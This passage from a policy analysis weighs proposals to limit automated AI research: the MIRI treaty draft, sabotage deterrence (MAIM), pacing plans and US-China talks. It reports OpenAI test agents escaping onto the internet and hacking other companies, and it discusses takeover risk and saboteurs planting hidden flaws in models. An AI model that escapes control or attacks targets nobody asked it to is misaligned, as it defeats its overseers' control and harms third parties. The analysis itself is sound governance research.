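Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of better general-purpose AI, and investors and the AI industry would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead over China, which they estimate at about six months. Inspectors who examined training code and data might leak commercial or military secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the treaty would, possibly in the hands of ten people or fewer.

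They also say that governments do not yet want such a treaty. One obstacle is the size of the AI industry. In his talk, Scher compared it with the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. He said that market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure measures sales and the second a company's stock-market value. Scher guessed that the AI industry was about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals.

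A narrower treaty that banned only fully automated research is attractive because it would let companies continue to train larger models as long as people directed the work. The MIRI draft would prevent every leading company from training a successor to its main product. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than ten times the computation the draft would permit. Governments that would refuse to give up larger models might still agree to keep people in charge of AI research.

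*A Tentative Draft* acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that leave a later halt possible. It advises against them, arguing that the danger is already clear and may not become much clearer before it is too late. This will not persuade a government that doubts the danger. A better argument is that it is hard to check how people use capable models, which is true even if the danger is smaller than MIRI believes. A narrow ban would cost companies less, but governments might hesitate to sign it if they could not tell whether others were complying.

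Scher and colleagues address the lack of political will by describing how the treaty might develop in stages, which they offer as a possibility and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The full treaty would take effect only after that. In the last two stages, countries would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, then eventually develop it.

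MIRI's *Summary* adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis. The stages would prepare governments to act if that happened. But AI companies would face no binding limits during the early stages, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread, methods improve and states build secret facilities. The models the full treaty was meant to prevent might already exist by the time governments were ready for it.

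### How the restrictions would end

The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles include no conditions for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest some separately. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an AI development project under global monitoring, and might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

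Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how such a treaty might end. He reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. He then graded several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI for accuracy (whether meeting the condition would show that the risk had fallen), verifiability (whether everyone could tell if it had been met), sovereignty (how much freedom governments would keep) and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before).

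| Condition or rule | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

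These grades are Finke's own judgments, but they help explain why Scher and colleagues' conditions for ending the ban would be hard to apply. Their demand for progress in alignment addresses the danger most directly, yet governments could disagree about which experts to trust and how much risk to accept. Low rates of misuse would be easier to measure, but they would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause incidents deliberately. If the ban could end only once a global project existed, a country whose participation was essential could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

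Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members would not have to settle the hardest scientific questions before signing. But Finke acknowledges that a fixed term would also let companies prepare to resume as soon as the limits expired. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

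If the United States and China disagreed about lifting the ban, the MIRI draft would let the more cautious government keep it in force indefinitely, because changing the treaty takes the consent of both. Under Finke's plan, the agreement would lapse unless the members renewed it, so the government more eager to resume could wait for it to expire. A country that expected to want to resume first would probably be more willing to sign Finke's agreement.

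Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice, instead of the draft's twelve. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center, so if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves, so they would make it surrender its chips first. A member that did so could not compete with the outside country, and the remaining members would have to stop that country themselves.

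## The case that threatened sabotage endangers agreement

The MIRI draft would make the threat of sabotage part of a treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to help bring one about. Critics of MAIM think the threat might start a war or might frighten nobody, and in either case governments would be no closer to an agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics' complaints about MAIM often apply to races for superintelligence in general. Rivals would misjudge one another's progress, and sudden breakthroughs would alarm them, even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperative measures, and that MAIM would at least limit it.

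The AI race itself causes fear and poor information, and the threat of sabotage makes them more dangerous. If the United States and China both promised never to attack an AI project, and each believed the other, American officials would still not know how far Chinese researchers had got and would still fear falling behind. But an official who misread a satellite picture would probably ask for more money for American AI, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead to an attack on a Chinese data center. Without the threat, companies would also have less reason to hide or fortify their computers.

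This counts against MAIM only if governments would otherwise leave one another's projects alone, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking about such attacks so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese officials expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, adopting MAIM now would add a danger the two countries do not yet face. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one side came to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

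### Attacking too early

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published their critique at RAND in March 2025. Besides calling the threat coercive, they argued that it would be very unstable and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr restates the argument, intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly ever be good enough to justify starting a war, because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack. A government that relied on sabotage would therefore want to act early, when it knew least.

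Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race. They think the escalation ladder would reduce it, because an uncertain government could begin with a small disruption.

The ladder helps only while its lower steps work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI projects may become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, which would leave only missile attacks and make deterrence "dangerously unstable". Even missiles might not be enough, because according to Mazarr neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a powerful state could instead block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. That would slow a rival's expansion but would not stop a recursion running on chips the rival already had.

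Mueller gives another reason to expect escalation in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country might try to deter sabotage by threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return. But a country that was losing the race might welcome that exchange, because it would lose less valuable projects than its rival. The leading country would have to threaten something its rival valued more, and any fighting could then spread beyond AI.

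Secret attacks are especially hard to deter because the attacker hopes to stay unidentified. Even if MAIM can work with anonymous saboteurs, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, anonymity could do great harm during negotiations. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since Russia cannot compete in AI. If Russia secretly did this while American and Chinese officials were discussing inspections, the Americans might blame China and walk out.

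### What rivals can see

In his AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes two mistakes a government could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Or the analysts might miss an important new model design, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

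Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely if governments mainly watch chips, computation and data centers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less and needed much less hardware than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold thinks governments should also track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. These are harder to observe than buildings, and at least a dozen American companies are working on them, some at several sites.

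Closer spying would create another problem, because an agent who finds out how near a laboratory is to superintelligence can also steal its methods. Each government would have a strong reason to keep its projects secret and to spread false information about them. A government that thought its rival suspected it of making a breakthrough might then expect an attack and decide to attack first, in what Arnold calls a preemptive spiral.

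Hendrycks and Khoja see poor visibility as another problem of the race itself. Others who worry about it do not blame MAIM either. In her RAND collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives is more dangerous than the AI itself. But the preemptive spiral is different, because it starts only if each side expects the other to attack. Arnold's objection to MAIM still applies to the spiral, although he wants to repair MAIM rather than abandon it.

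In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the plan for getting better information is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross a red line, but without inspections they cannot tell which projects have crossed it. The only way out he sees is to threaten other things, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI. States would have reason to resist such blackmail, and others could trust the resulting inspections only after close scrutiny.

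The problem is not completely circular, because spies can give a government grounds for suspicion before it has any inspectors. The owner of a harmless data center may also want inspections because its rival has poor information. But then the threat gives a government the most leverage over innocent rivals when it is most likely to attack them by mistake.

### Whether governments would make the threat, or believe it

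*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI deterrence lacks some of these conditions and may lack the rest.

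Hendrycks and Khoja consider some of these conditions irrelevant, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. But both sides would still have to understand the threat, since a threat cannot deter someone who has not noticed it. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that limited visibility and doubt about whether attacks would work make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. They did not think either problem was serious while AI companies had poor security and there were few leading data centers.

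Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, because a rival might steal the model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon likewise thinks AI is unlikely to give a government high confidence that it could destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that an enemy smuggled in or delivered by undersea drone. Fearon concludes that governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from building superintelligence first.

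Governments might still act on an exaggerated fear, as Mueller warns in the same collection. But doubts about a decisive lead are a problem for a treaty as well as for MAIM, because a government that does not expect automated research to put anyone far ahead has little reason to sabotage it or to sign an agreement against it.

Even a frightened government might not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar warnings from American generals as evidence that vague threats can deter. If those warnings also deter Chinese sabotage of American data centers, they weaken MAIM.

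Even a credible threat could obstruct an agreement. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Americans might see negotiating under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail, so their government might refuse a settlement that was in its interest. It could instead promise massive retaliation, fortify its data centers and conceal its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. The strategy would make inspections much harder to arrange, since the government would be relying on secrecy for its safety.

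After Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to the critics, Delaney estimated how likely MAIM was to work, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. He gave a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work.

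The figures are personal judgments about the chance of a slowdown, which might not lead to a treaty. Delaney sees ways that it could. A China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, and American leaders could avoid appearing to surrender by saying they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns. He thinks the slowdown would last only with good verification, because otherwise each side would feel pressure to cheat first.

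### How much sabotage would hurt

Rehman and his colleagues see little difference between obeying and being sabotaged, because they assume a sabotaged state would lose its AI programme. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do even that much damage. Developers whose training run has been corrupted can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He acknowledges that these games are a small sample.

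Delay may not deter a government that expects an enormous prize. Suppose, for illustration, that it values superintelligence at $10 trillion, must spend $500 billion to attempt it, and thinks sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project. The remaining 10 percent chance is worth $1 trillion on average, twice the cost of trying. This is why Abecassis thinks the attacker would have to threaten more than the project itself, at a much greater risk of war. He also recognises that a high chance of losing its investment might deter a cautious government, even if the average result looked favourable.

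Hendrycks and Khoja think slowing a determined state and raising its costs would still be useful. Delaney adds that saboteurs could insert hidden flaws into a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make its owners afraid to use it for military purposes.

The objection that halting would hurt a state as much as sabotage would is weaker if an agreement bans only fully automated research. A state that complied would keep its data centers, its commercial AI and its human-led research, and could lose some of them by cheating. Its rivals would also give up fully automated research, so complying would not put it behind. The objection is stronger against a treaty like the MIRI draft, which would require states to stop developing their leading models.

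### Protection in place of threats

Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, so he would also make AI systems and society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want more resilient AI infrastructure, and they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

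A country that can survive sabotage has less reason to panic or to strike first. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for inspectors to confirm that a country had declared them all. These measures would also make sabotage a weaker penalty for breaking an agreement. Mueller recognises part of the problem in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noting that a state cannot both make itself as safe as possible from attack and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. An agreement would probably have to favour protections that do not hide anything, such as spare equipment and better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

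### The dispute over vague red lines

Abecassis thinks a red line has to meet three conditions. A state must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see when it has crossed, and governments must be able to explain the line clearly. Recursion meets these conditions poorly because AI systems take over research gradually. A company could keep adding automation in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

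Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automated research, would not fully solve this. Training a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too. Its developers cannot predict exactly how good it will be, and they can improve it after training. Arnold also wants governments to set "clear thresholds for action".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a precise line is only one way to influence a rival, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what one would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never shoot.

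Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also shows a rival how close it can safely go. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger people worry about. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

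Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. But a government can be vague about what would provoke it or about how it would respond, and the two kinds of vagueness have different effects. In Abecassis's example of Taiwan, the United States does not say whether it would fight if China invaded, but everyone would recognise an invasion. With recursion, governments might be unsure both whether the offence had happened and what would follow.

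### Why a treaty needs a clearer line

Suppose China hinted that it would sabotage any American company that automated too much of its research, without saying whether the limit was 50 percent of the work or 90 percent. A cautious company might stop at 40 percent. The vagueness would suit China, because the company would give up more than China might have insisted on.

If the two countries signed a treaty that banned "too much" automation, the American government would have to tell its companies what they may do, and the companies would ask for the most permissive reading. If one company automated 80 percent of its research, Chinese officials could call this a violation while American officials sincerely denied it. Each government would also have a reason to read the ban loosely at home and strictly abroad. Inspectors could report the 80 percent accurately and still be unable to say whether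 the company had broken the rules.

A state that signs a treaty also expects something in return for complying, including safety from attack. If it does not know what counts as compliance, it cannot be sure of earning that safety. It might reasonably decide to keep its research secret or prepare for sabotage even while trying to comply.

The continuing talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could help the two governments agree on a definition. A treaty would have to put that definition in writing and make it binding on both, because otherwise either government could change its interpretation after the other had complied. The treaty could still leave the penalties uncertain, which would preserve some of the deterrent value of ambiguity while keeping the rules clear.

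The parties could also set an exact limit well short of the real danger, so that a small measurement error would not be disastrous, though they would have to give up some useful research. Abecassis would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than a company's research methods. Such a limit would be much clearer than a ban on recursion, but it would also restrict AI development that people direct.

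## The case for pacing automated research, and how governments have responded

Governments could also build the means to enforce a limit on automated AI research first and set the exact limit later. Supporters of this approach, which they call pacing, want states to be able to slow the research if it becomes dangerous, but they do not ask for a ban now. They would rely on laws, outside evaluators and negotiation instead of a threat of sabotage.

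### From an option to slow down to slowing down now

The term spread after 28 July 2026, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

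The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and that they argued no company or country could slow down alone.

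This restraint made the letter easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi observes that people could support preparing to intervene even if they thought it was too early to intervene or disagreed about how bad the danger was.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies must slow down now. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, but he believes an extra year or two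 of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

Paul Christiano holds a similar view. He headed safety at the American government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he spoke only for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures in November. In the text he published with Rob Wiblin, he estimates that if companies built AI as fast as they could, the chance of AI systems taking control from people would be roughly even. He says this is a subjective opinion, not the result of a quantitative model. Wiblin, who introduces the lectures, summarises Christiano's advice as saying that we should probably slow down now, until people have the security and governance to brake later "when it counts".

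The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued in an August 2026 report that present evidence does not justify slowing down, but that the government should prepare for a slowdown.

| | When to slow down | What to slow down | Approach to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open letter | Not yet | Automated AI development | An international effort with American support |
| IFP | When research crosses an agreed threshold | Only the most dangerous automated research | Joint guidelines, with tighter controls on chips |
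| Amodei | Now | Improvements in the abilities of AI models | Coordination where possible, with controls on chips |
| Christiano and Wiblin | Probably now | AI development on its present course | International coordination |

### How a conditional slowdown would work

IFP's plan begins with deciding which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as researching how to make further automation safer, defending against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, or widening the use of existing AI.

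Suppose a company uses 60,000 chips for automated research and 40,000 to serve customers. Its AI systems then begin making a year's worth of progress every month, which crosses a threshold. The company might cut automated research to 20,000 chips, give 20,000 to safety research and use the remaining 20,000 to serve more customers. No chips would stand idle, and the company might earn more than before. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under such a plan than it does today.

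This would be much easier for companies to accept than the MIRI treaty, which would stop them from training larger models. But it would be harder for a rival to check, because a data center that had switched from research to customer service could look the same from outside. IFP therefore wants the government to develop verification technology before anyone needs it.

A conditional plan could also bring together people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects automated research to run into bottlenecks can accept a strict rule for a very rapid speed-up because they don't expect the rule ever to apply, while someone who expects a speed-up gets the rule in place beforehand. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would make such compromises possible. But the two would still have to agree on a threshold, and one low enough to give early warning might also apply to research that turned out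 to be harmless.

IFP leaves the numerical thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government agency where Christiano worked, which would consult AI companies, chip makers and independent evaluators. CAISI would also recommend how much human oversight automated research needs. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, so officials would still have to decide whether to act, possibly within days and against the wishes of a company that disputed the measurements. IFP thinks planning ahead would be useful even if nobody followed the plan exactly.

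IFP's proposed first steps are meant to be worth taking even if AI research is never fully automated. It recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, strengthening defences against hacking and disease, and requiring companies to disclose more about how they manage the risks of automated research. It points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

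Bills in Congress would close part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Neither bill had become law when IFP wrote its report. Under both, mainly American officials would get information about American companies, and China would get it only if the US government chose to share the reports.

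### A waiting period between models

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made his own proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined an American law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Full recursive self-improvement is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call recursion.

Under this rule, a company that had trained an advanced model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make the next generation more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests.

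The faster the research, the more a fixed wait would slow it. If each generation of AI needed 30 days to produce the next, a company could produce twelve generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 120 days and cut the number to three. A company that needed a year for each generation would be slowed proportionately much less. But either company could keep using its older models during the wait. The rule might therefore slow a recursion without preventing it, unless the law also required people to direct the work.

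A waiting period has a practical advantage over IFP's thresholds. It would apply to every advanced model, so officials would not have to decide in a hurry whether the danger had arrived. Inspectors would still have to know when a company finished training a model and how it had used the model since.

Anthropic has begun a trial of the idea. According to NTV, it waits 14 days after training a model before using it to improve its successors' abilities. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading company can accept some delay, but two weeks is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose, and Anthropic can end the trial at any time.

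An American law would not bind Chinese companies. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, two 90-day waits could use it up. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. IFP also wants stronger chip controls, to give the United States more time and leverage. These controls might make a unilateral slowdown safer, but they would also give China a reason to see pacing as a plan to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This is a newspaper's opinion rather than the government's negotiating position, but Chinese officials may well share the suspicion.

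### Objections to pacing

Both critics and supporters have called pacing vague. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, calls the letter's request vague, and IFP says the same of the term itself. One person might support pacing and mean a few extra weeks of testing, while another might mean several years without larger models. This ambiguity helped the letter attract signatures, but it left governments without a specific proposal to negotiate. IFP and Amodei have partly answered the objection. A wait of 60 to 90 days is specific enough to debate, but IFP's thresholds will remain vague until somebody writes them.

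The objection that pacing may come too late is more serious. IFP wants to prepare before slowing down, by hiring staff, agreeing on thresholds and developing ways to check compliance. Christiano would probably slow down first, to give people time for those preparations. His order is safer if he is right that there is a meaningful risk of takeover even in the next 6 to 12 months, because Congress could easily spend that long on a single bill.

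IFP replies that the evidence does not yet justify slowing down. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, but a simple forecast by METR puts the automation of 99 percent of AI research tasks at 2032. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently, had found no recent acceleration by August 2026. Full automation might also only keep progress at its present rate. These uncertainties are a good reason to doubt any particular date but a weaker reason to wait, because a speed-up could begin before officials had the information to recognise it. IFP acknowledges that there might be little notice.

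Slowing down would also delay benefits. Both IFP and Amodei expect advanced AI to help cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a delay could mean more deaths. IFP answers that chips taken from automated research could serve these purposes directly, for example by running scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It adds that if the government has no plan and something goes wrong, the public may demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers, which would also stop useful AI. These arguments are strongest for a short, narrow slowdown. If the most valuable discoveries need AI much more capable than today's, giving existing models more chips would not produce them.

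Amodei also rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If his main worry is that China would keep developing AI during a pause, a verified agreement could resolve it. But if he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, he would oppose a pause even if China could prove that it was complying.

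Others distrust Amodei as an advocate for pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. Amodei now largely agrees, which is why he proposes a law. But a company that helps write the law might still prefer rules it can meet more easily than its competitors.

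The law would also depend on people who could see inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI followed. Thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If companies keep secrets from evaluators they chose themselves, they will probably resist Chinese inspectors much more strongly.

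Some American politicians consider all of this too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill, proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Their aim is closer to MIRI's treaty than to IFP's plan, although an American law could not stop other countries from building it.

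### The Rome Declaration

Twelve days before the open letter, a different group took a firmer position. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and AI company staff, met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July. Clarke reports that their Rome Declaration called for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" of AI systems "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" them.

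The declaration puts the burden of proof on the developer, which should not start fully automated research until the means of control exist. IFP's plan lets a company continue automating its research until somebody shows that it has crossed a threshold. If nobody had yet built reliable controls, the declaration would immediately rule out a recursion, however slow or harmless it appeared, while IFP's plan would allow it below the threshold.

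The declaration is also narrower than a ban on fully automated research, since it would permit a recursion that people could monitor and stop. The passage does not specify who must be able to monitor it. A company could claim that its own staff could do this, as OpenAI might have done before its agents escaped. A rival government would want its own people, or at least inspectors it trusted, to be able to watch and stop the research. That would require something like the joint off-switch that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention.

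The treaty the participants explicitly requested concerns a different danger, the careless use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons. They could not commit any government to either goal. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration a useful starting point and said its value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

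By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly committed to limiting automated AI research. They had agreed to hold talks and warn each other about AI incidents. According to American officials, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in September, shortly before and during Xi's visit to the White House. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The American government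 calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because it now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the arrangement an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. He also said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both are among the dangers people fear from a recursion, but neither topic includes limits on the research that might lead to them.

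In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

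Even a well-staffed channel might not reveal a recursion. Governments would presumably use it when something had gone wrong, such as an escape by AI agents. A company that deliberately started fully automated research might see nothing to report, and its government might not know. If one government suspected the other, it could still use the channel to ask for an explanation before doing anything drastic, but it would have no agreed way to check the answer.

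Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The understanding concerns the use of weapons, so it would not cover an AI company in which machines designed the next model.

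Xi put the aim more broadly, telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi named no forbidden activity and no way to check compliance. His statement could be read as an objection to research that no person directs, but a government could also allow fully automated research while maintaining that people were still in control.

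Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, The Epoch Times). Frudd also quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd does not explain what the guardrails were, and the White House did not answer a request for comment. On the same trip, VOA reports, Trump described AI as "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it". He has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. His comments are compatible with a modest agreement with China, but hard to reconcile with an international body that could inspect American companies and restrict their research.

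The round of talks planned for November seems to have produced no public result. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a 23 November discussion of how the two countries were advancing the dialogue and the incident channel, but no news of a separate session appears to have followed by early December.

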